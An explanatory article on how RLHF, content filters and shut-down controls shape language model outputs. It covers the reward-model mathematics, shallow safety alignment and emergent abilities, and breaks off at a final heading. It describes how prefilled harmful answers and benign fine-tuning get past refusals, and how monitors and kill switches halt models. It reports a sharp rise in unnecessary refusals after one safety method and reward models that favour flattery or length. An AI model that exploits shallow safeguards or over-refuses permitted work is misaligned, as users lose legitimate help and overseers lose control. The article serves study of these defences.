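# What RLHF, content filters and shut-down controls can and cannot do about language model outputs

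## What are the three controls, and what are they meant to control?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and answer a user by continuing what the user has typed. Nobody writes their answers in advance or the rules that produce them, so a company that wants its model to stay polite, or to withhold instructions for a weapon, has to influence it by other means. Three are in wide use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is further training that makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A content filter is a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. A shut-down control, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means of stopping, restricting or withdrawing a running model,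 from ending one session to cutting the power.

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the outputs that worry developers into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and help for people with bad intentions. Some of the hardest cases arise in ordinary use, when nobody has bad intentions. A model can have properties that nobody designed, give answers that nobody could have foreseen, and repeat stereotypes from the text it learned from.

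### How a model produces an answer

*Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory (Jiang, 2026), uses the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" as an example. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next: 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor", 0.11 for "sofa" and 0.29 for all other tokens combined. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Ji and colleagues point out that this procedure has no built-in check on whether the result is useful, correct or harmful.

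The software could always take the likeliest token. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* notes that this tends to produce formulaic or repetitive text, so developers leave some chance in and regulate it with a setting called temperature. The effect is large. At the probabilities in Jiang's example, two runs will pick the same word less than a quarter of the time: 0.41² + 0.19² + 0.11² is about 0.22, and the rest of the vocabulary adds less than 0.03 if no other token is likelier than "sofa". From the first difference on, each run is continuing a different text. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is the product

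p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

and such products shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, will come out word for word less than once in a billion runs. Many other wordings mean much the same, of course, so the gist of an answer is far easier to foresee than its text.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training. CSET explains the process with a nursery rhyme. The model receives "Mary" and estimates which words might follow. The training program compares the estimate with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the parameters to make "had" more likely. Then it does the same with "Mary had". The adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches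 zero. After training on trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, a language model trained only to predict text.

### Where undesigned properties come from

Older language programs followed rules of grammar and logic that people wrote by hand. A base model has no such rules. *The persona selection model*, by Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*, the longer research post behind Anthropic's text. A model needs something like long multiplication to correctly continue a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, although nobody has programmed it to multiply.

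In 2017 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, trained a model only to predict product reviews, one character at a time. The researchers were surprised to find, as CSET recounts, that part of the model had become extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A reviewer's mood presumably helps to predict the next sentence, so the model had learned to detect it.

Models pick up prejudice in the same way. Expecting a phrase that is common in the training text improves a model's predictions, whether the phrase is a fact, a popular error or a slur. In a second explainer, CSET mentions base models that associate words related to Islam with violence, and a base version of GPT-3 that sometimes produced the claim that cracking one's knuckles can lead to arthritis. The same base model could continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line stood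 in an exam paper. That continuation is useless as an answer even though it is a good prediction, which shows why developers do not simply sell base models as chatbots.

### One request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose a school caretaker asks a hardware shop's chatbot, which runs on a commercial model, what cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is sensible, but a poisoner might ask a similar one.

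The developer finished RLHF before release, perhaps months earlier. Annotators compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The developer used those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The training program then adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The operators are the developer's own training teams and the paid workers who compare answers. OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors for this in 2022, according to Ji and colleagues, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". These people see sample answers to training prompts. They never see the caretaker's question, and their choices can affect the reply only through the parameters, which are the same for every user.

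When the caretaker sends the question, the shop's software adds its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and sends everything to the developer. A filter may then check the text before the model starts to respond. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its filters as "separate AI systems" that detect possible misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic had tuned the filters cautiously and diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry, so the caretaker might well have received the weaker model's answer. Across all traffic, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

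Filters can also act while the model is writing an answer, or on the finished text before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and can stop an unsafe answer midway. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time and automatically searches across many conversations for unsafe patterns.

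The developer's safeguards staff run most of this, but businesses that build on the model can run safeguards too. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that use Claude to consider adding filters, limiting users to a fixed set of prompts, and warning, throttling or suspending repeat offenders. A filter on a single exchange can use only the conversation, so it cannot check whether the user really is a caretaker or what they do next. Wider monitoring partly makes up for this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions, then looks for behaviour that seems to break the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign.

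Shut-down controls act on the running service. To use one, a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, since there is no physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) covers a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets a business customer halt anything from one request to a whole company's account. An automatic monitor can also trigger a stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop the task, after which a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before work continues. These classifiers detect problems much as a filter does, but stopping the task is a small shut-down, so filters and shut-down controls overlap.

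Governments can also order a shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to verify nationality at scale, so the order was in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models and later restored them. A government can issue such an order without knowing about any particular prompt or answer. If the hardware shop's chatbot had run on one of those models, the caretaker would have lost it along with everyone else.

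### Three problems of different kinds

An emergent property is an ability or habit that a model develops without anyone designing it or directly training it. (Jiang uses "emergent" more narrowly, for skills that appear only past a certain scale.) A Claude model running a vending-machine business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the human characters in the training text, which the model draws on when it writes the assistant's side of a conversation. They explain emotional language in a similar way. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy when a bug is solved, and the researchers know of nothing in the later training that would directly encourage either.

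An unpredictable output is an answer that developers could not have predicted from their tests, because it is rare, varies between runs or arises in an untested situation. For example, a student may ask a chatbot for sources and get real articles, then ask again and get an invented one. Developers can sometimes forecast how often bad answers will occur without knowing when. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

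A relayed stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that a model takes from its training text and repeats or acts on. Ji and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose training pictures show only male doctors, which will consistently produce men when asked for a doctor. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories can similarly call every doctor "he".

These are different kinds of thing, which matters for any attempt to control them. An emergent property is a disposition that, like the brittleness of a glass, exists even when nobody is testing it. An unpredictable output is a single event, with a text that someone can read and judge. A relayed stereotype usually exists only as a pattern across many answers. One story about a male doctor is unobjectionable, but the proportion of male doctors across a hundred stories may not be, nor may the difference between answers to two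 prompts that differ only in a name. Anthropic's evaluators test for such patterns by asking about topics such as jobs and healthcare and checking whether mentioning a person's gender, race or religion biases the answer.

These kinds overlap, since nobody designs a stereotype into a model and a disposition can be seen only through events. But a filter that reads one answer at a time can block a threat and will still pass a story about a doctor that is harmless on its own, while an annotator can influence a disposition only to the extent that it shows in the answers being compared.

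### Why these are added controls

All three controls act on a model whose knowledge and associations have already formed. This is plain for filters and shut-down controls. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights (parameters). The general public gets the configuration with stricter safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and vetted customers get the more permissive one.

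RLHF does change the model's parameters, so the description needs evidence in this case. Marks and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a base model typically still works on the same model after post-training (the training that follows text prediction), which suggests that the model keeps using the concepts it formed earlier. CSET reaches a compatible view from evidence about behaviour. Further training can undo fine-tuning, sometimes by accident, and CSET concludes that current techniques leave harmful capabilities in the model but keep it from expressing them in most circumstances.

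RLHF can still add a lot to a model. It played a large part in turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, and CSET argues that "predicting the next word" no longer accurately describes models trained this way. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The amount of post-training increased substantially during 2025, and Anthropic acknowledges that longer and more intensive post-training may weaken a model's tie to the characters it learned from text. Some post-training also has purposes other than restraint. OpenAI, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer.

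Developers can also select or clean the training data, though Ji and colleagues cite a study in which filtering made harmful text less likely but also lowered scores on standard benchmarks. They can apply supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on curated examples, such as a more balanced set of doctors. And they can write safety instructions into the system prompt, which improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests when Anthropic tested the model in its own chat product.

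The 2023 CSET primer by Ji and colleagues groups techniques for controlling outputs by stage of development: training data, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and related methods, then filters on prompts and outputs. It does not include stopping a running model. Ji and colleagues compared the techniques to sledgehammers rather than scalpels, since a model steered away from violence may also fail to describe the plot of an R-rated film. They judged success by how often a model produces bad text, not whether it ever does, and complained that outsiders had little data on how well the techniques worked in the leading models. Developers now publish many more figures, mostly from their own tests.

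The primer also notes that filters and shut-down controls depend on the developer, or someone answerable to it, running the model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, known as open weights, a user can run the model without the filters, and the developer can't switch it off. The effects of RLHF are in the parameters, so they come with the download, but Ji and colleagues point to research in which further fine-tuning weakened a developer's safeguards even when the person doing it didn't intend to weaken them.

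## How does RLHF change what a model says, and what does it leave in place?

RLHF makes some answers more likely and others less likely. How much it can change these probabilities depends on what the training tries to maximise, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually follows a round of supervised fine-tuning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The fine-tuned model writes the pairs of answers that annotators compare. Once a reward model is ready to score new answers, the last phase of training adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters.

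Annotators supply choices, but the reward model has to supply numbers. To get from one to the other, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to pick either. An answer that scores 1 point higher is picked 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher is picked 88% of the time. For each recorded choice, the training program adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. Because this formula depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to the score of every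 answer to a prompt would fit the annotators' choices equally well. A high score therefore means only that an answer is better than other answers to the same prompt, which may be poor.

Developers can't simply maximise the score. Without some restraint, language models in this kind of training often learn to write nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was before this last phase. The training maximises

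E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The first term is the average score of π's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π shifts towards answers the starting model rarely gave. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for that shift.

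### The best possible outcome

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues make the starting point of their own method:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the optimal policy π*. If Z(x) is the sum of those results before rescaling, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well.

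For any two answers, Z(x) cancels out:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The starting model gives the bad answer with probability 0.02, and the bad answer's score is 2 lower than the good one's. With β = 0.5, the odds of the bad answer are multiplied by e^(−4), or about 0.018, so they fall from 0.0204 to 0.00037. The probability of the bad answer is then about 1 in 2,700.

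The bad answer's probability does not fall to zero because removing the remaining 0.00037 would raise the average score by about 0.00075 but the penalty by about 0.00093. A smaller β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the bad answer would come up about once in 24 billion tries, but training could also push the model further toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. No positive β makes the probability exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of options, if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. Language models normally meet that condition because the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero.

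The other consequence is that when two answers have equal scores, the exponential factor is e^0 = 1 and their relative odds don't change. For example, a model might make the doctor in a bedtime story a man nine times out of ten. If the reward model scores the stories on plot and style, regardless of the doctor's sex, the ratio is still nine to one at the optimum. A reward model with its own bias would change the ratio. Casper and colleagues point out that this kind of training works like Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, and that social biases from internet text can persist through it.

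The formula also helps clarify a dispute about how much RLHF can add. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws on recent experiments to argue that reinforcement learning redistributes the use of abilities a model already has. That agrees with CSET's conclusion that harmful capabilities survive safety training, and it fits the formula, which multiplies existing probabilities. But multiplication can make a rare answer common. With β = 0.5, an answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores 4 points above all the others ends up at about 3 in 4, which would look to a user like a new ability.

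Real training only approximates the optimum. Z(x) can't be summed over all possible answers, so the program works from samples and never scores an answer that isn't sampled. All answers also depend on the same parameters, so a change meant for one can affect others. Casper and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is unstable and tends to make a model's answers less varied. A real model may therefore be more or less likely to give a bad answer than the formula predicts.

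Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x), and the last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same optimum as RLHF and is much simpler to run, so many academic studies of safety training use it in place of full RLHF.

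### How far into an answer the change reaches

The formula treats an answer as one unit, but a model writes it token by token, and the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A developer could therefore make a harmful answer very rare by lowering only the probability of its first token and leaving the other probabilities unchanged.

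In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained and base versions of two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at every token of each answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained Llama began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

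The opening words of a reply largely determined whether the model refused. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

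Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training material. People who write example answers do not start a harmful text and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why safety training tends to change the opening of a response more than the rest. Training changes a model most where its prediction was poor. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.02, the push on that token's internal score is 0.98 (one minus the probability), and if it already gives 0.99, the push is 0.01. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens leave little to learn. Lyu and colleagues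 prove that the push vanishes as those probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The proof also covers only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it explains a tendency but does not show that RLHF must act mainly on the opening.

Further training can extend a model's safety behaviour beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training samples contained a normal refusal, and the other half contained up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it in 51.5% of cases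 and the retrained model in 2.9%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. In a test of general usefulness against an older OpenAI model, the original model won 51.8% of comparisons and the retrained model won 49.5%.

They also studied why fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. Training the same Llama model on a standard dataset of dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma lost very little safety on the same dataset even without this protection, so the weakness varies between models.

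By 2026 researchers were measuring the later tokens directly. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had been removed, and retrained them with DPO. They trained one version on the preference pairs in random order and another in three stages from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe one. After each stage, the current model became the new starting model for the penalty. In the worked example above, three rounds with the same scores would apply the factor e^(−4) three times, reducing the probability of the bad answer to about 1 in 8 million. Kumar and colleagues used different pairs in each stage, so this calculation overstates the gain to expect from their method, but it shows why restarting the penalty helps.

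The measure of depth is the difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained and trained models give to each token of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 answers, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the difference reached 3.3 for the ordinary version and 9.0 for the staged version. With natural logarithms, this means that ordinary training typically made an unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training about 8,000 times, so even ordinary training had an effect well beyond the opening. Summed over all positions, the difference was roughly three times as large with staged training. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average share of harmful answers fell from 23.5% with the ordinary version to 9.9% with the staged version, and unnecessary refusals stayed near zero.

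*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Models trained with its method diverge strongly from the base model throughout their answers to safety questions, but only slightly on general questions. There is also evidence that a model's internal activity contains more information about a bad answer than its output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from this activity as the answer gets longer, and developers can use the signal to trigger a refusal partway through.

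In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues still treat shallowness as normal and try to exploit it. If the first tokens of a response determine the rest, a model can use them to assess the user's intent and write down an explicit decision to comply or refuse. They rewarded the model when that decision was right. Over five sets of adversarial conversations, the share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for a Qwen model of the same size. General abilities hardly changed. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but unnecessary refusals rose sharply on the XSB test, from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

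Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept Qi and colleagues' finding for the models tested but warn against assuming that all safety-trained models share the same shallow structure. Outsiders can't easily check whether the largest commercial models have this structure, because the measurement requires probabilities from both the trained and base versions.

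### What the choices can teach

RLHF can only train a model toward what the scores reward, however deeply it changes the model. In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise. They called a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a method other than RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
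|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Unrepresentative, prejudiced or malicious annotators; careless mistakes; annotators who do not see everything relevant; skewed choice of examples | People judge difficult work badly; people can be misled; good feedback is expensive; quick kinds of feedback carry little information |
| Reward model | Reward models are hard to evaluate | One person's values do not fit a single score; a diverse society's fit even less; reward models can draw the wrong lesson from correct labels; optimising an imperfect score exploits its errors |
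| Optimisation | Unstable training; weakness against adversaries; biases inherited from the base model; loss of variety | A model can fail in new situations even if all its rewards were correct; optimal agents tend to seek power |

They list two further problems, both tractable, that come from training the reward model and the language model together. They admit that the line between the columns is not sharp, but two of their examples illustrate it. In one experiment, annotators watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same. A second camera angle would probably have fixed that. In another, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time, and it is much less clear what else they could be shown that would help.

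Four of the five reward-model problems are listed as fundamental. The mathematics above shows how one of them, disagreement between people, affects the model's answers. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model gives both equally often, the Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. At the optimum, A's share is then 69% with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the value Kumar and colleagues used, it is 98%, so the answer preferred by 40% of annotators nearly disappears. Casper and colleagues describe this effect as "the majority wins" and note that it may disadvantage under-represented groups.

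It also matters who the annotators are. OpenAI reported that about half of its annotators for an early RLHF project were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Casper and colleagues consider selecting representative annotators a tractable problem. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, give a reason to doubt that better recruitment would be enough. Paid raters have an incentive to choose what they think their employers want, and the employers are mostly American or at least Western. Even a worldwide workforce could therefore favour answers that fit one company's idea of good behaviour.

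The same critics object to how little the companies define their terms. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2022 about "helpful" and "harmless" that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Users seldom learn who the raters were or what instructions they had. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues fear that such systems will spread the values of dominant groups without anyone agreeing to them. They don't dispute that RLHF has improved language models, but they conclude that no purely technical method can align a general-purpose model with values that differ between communities and change over time. They would prefer smaller models built for limited purposes.

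One of their more specific complaints is that asking which of two answers is less harmful allows a harmful answer to be chosen as long as the other is worse. Kumar and colleagues later measured how common this is by having a language model classify the answers in two public datasets widely used for safety training. In the first, PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the answers that annotators had chosen were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, since many had been rejected for being less helpful. A reward model can learn from a choice between two harmful answers which one is worse, but not that a refusal would have been better than both.

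### How well RLHF works in practice

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that RLHF had largely solved the problem of models producing toxic text for users who had not asked for it. GPT-3 was already good enough in 2021 for much of what people later did with ChatGPT, such as writing school essays, but in their view its tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes made it unfit for the public. Even an innocuous prompt like "Two Muslims walked into a" could trigger them. Meta released a model called Galactica shortly before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense, while ChatGPT stayed available and an industry grew up around it.

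The essay makes no such claim about people who set out to cause harm, since they can train their own model or pay someone to remove the safeguards from an open one. It compares RLHF to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage and partial success is useful. According to the essay, the comparison no longer holds once a model can access someone's email or act on its own.

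The evidence for this claim is mostly the history of products, but later figures fit it. OpenAI forecast a very low rate of harassing replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make it very different from GPT-3, although RLHF isn't the only reason. The claim is strongest for obviously offensive text, because annotators can recognize it and rate it lower.

Other accidental harms are harder to see. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 455 pairs of a picture and an innocent-sounding question in which the danger lies in what would happen next, along with versions of the questions that make the harmful intent explicit. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that handles images, missed the danger in 92.3% of the innocent versions and 54.5% of the explicit ones. After DPO on a safety dataset, its failure rate fell by 38.9 percentage points on the explicit versions but only 14.1 on the innocent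 ones. The same kind of training made the results slightly worse on Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and more capable model. Written safety rules for each category of danger helped far more, so the model was capable of at least some of the foresight that the preference data had not drawn out.

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that when a proxy score rises, the real goal may improve, stagnate or decline, and that the only way to find out is to measure the goal separately. They therefore reject a frequent criticism of RLHF, that because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, optimising it harder must make the two diverge. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the separate measurement was unexpectedly favourable. Staged training increased how often their models ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one on held-out pairs by only one to three percentage points, but the share of harmful answers to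 unfamiliar requests fell by 13.6 points.

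## Why does feedback training produce behaviour that nobody asked for?

RLHF rewards particular answers to particular prompts, and a model generalises from them. This generalisation helped in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but it can also give a model habits that neither annotators nor developers intended.

Researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that appear with scale and for habits that a model learns in one training condition and then shows in unrelated ones. The abilities mostly form before feedback training, while the model learns to predict text, but the habits can come from the feedback itself.

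### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. Addition was a popular example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites an early study in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later beat chance, so the problem had been size. Safety researchers worried that if useful abilities could appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

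In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. If p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 as models grow, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.75, 1 and 0.25.

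Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that small models assigned gradually higher probabilities to the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat, but this did not help anyone predict when accuracy would rise. Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good way to grade arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong, but the sum is 9724, so the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from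 the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives direct evidence against the objection. It reports that on two large multiple-choice tests, performance rose sharply once a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. Researchers had usually plotted a single training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models split into those that could handle longer sums than the ones in training and those that could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Someone who had trained only one model per size could, by chance, have seen either a sudden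 jump or a smooth rise.

They then took 80 copies of a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format. With 10%, some copies still scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A larger model learned the format reliably from the 10% mix. The runs still split into successes and failures when scored on a continuous scale, so the scoring method alone cannot explain the split.

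The change inside a model can be just as abrupt. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the two largest sizes every run learned it, though at different times, and at smaller sizes some runs never did. The ability appeared when several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, began selecting the right ones. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

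The debate is therefore no longer about whether the jumps are real. A single model may acquire an ability suddenly even though the chance of acquiring it rises smoothly with size. This is also consistent with a large survey, described by Berti and colleagues, that compared thousands of published models on twelve tests and found gradual, uneven trends but no sharp threshold. The experiments with many training runs used small models, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. If the same pattern holds for leading models, a developer that trains its largest model once could at best forecast the odds that the model will have a given ability.

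### How feedback rewards what nobody has noticed

Developers can deliberately collect feedback only on qualities they have noticed, because they need prompts that bring out the quality and annotators who can recognise it. Annotators can still reward an unnoticed quality by accident, because they choose between whole answers. If the answers they prefer also tend to be longer or more flattering, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery.

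*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases of this kind to the training data of popular reward models, where the chosen and rejected answers differ in these surface features. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models are biased towards the writing style of particular families of language models, which can push RLHF towards familiar phrasing rather than quality.

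Feedback training can greatly amplify a preference too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose annotators choose the answer with a certain mannerism 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2, which at the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the mannerism by about 7.4. A mannerism that appeared in 1% of answers would then appear in about 7%. Millions of users might notice it, even though an annotator who read a few dozen comparisons would have seen nothing unusual.

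Something like this may explain why chatbots became so fond of the word "delve". According to the essay *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), the researchers Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the network's design, the sampling method or the raw training text was responsible. Their tests were consistent with RLHF playing a role, but the researchers left the cause open. Outsiders can rarely settle such a question because they cannot inspect the rewards. OpenAI inspected its own rewards in two cases and published the results.

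### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

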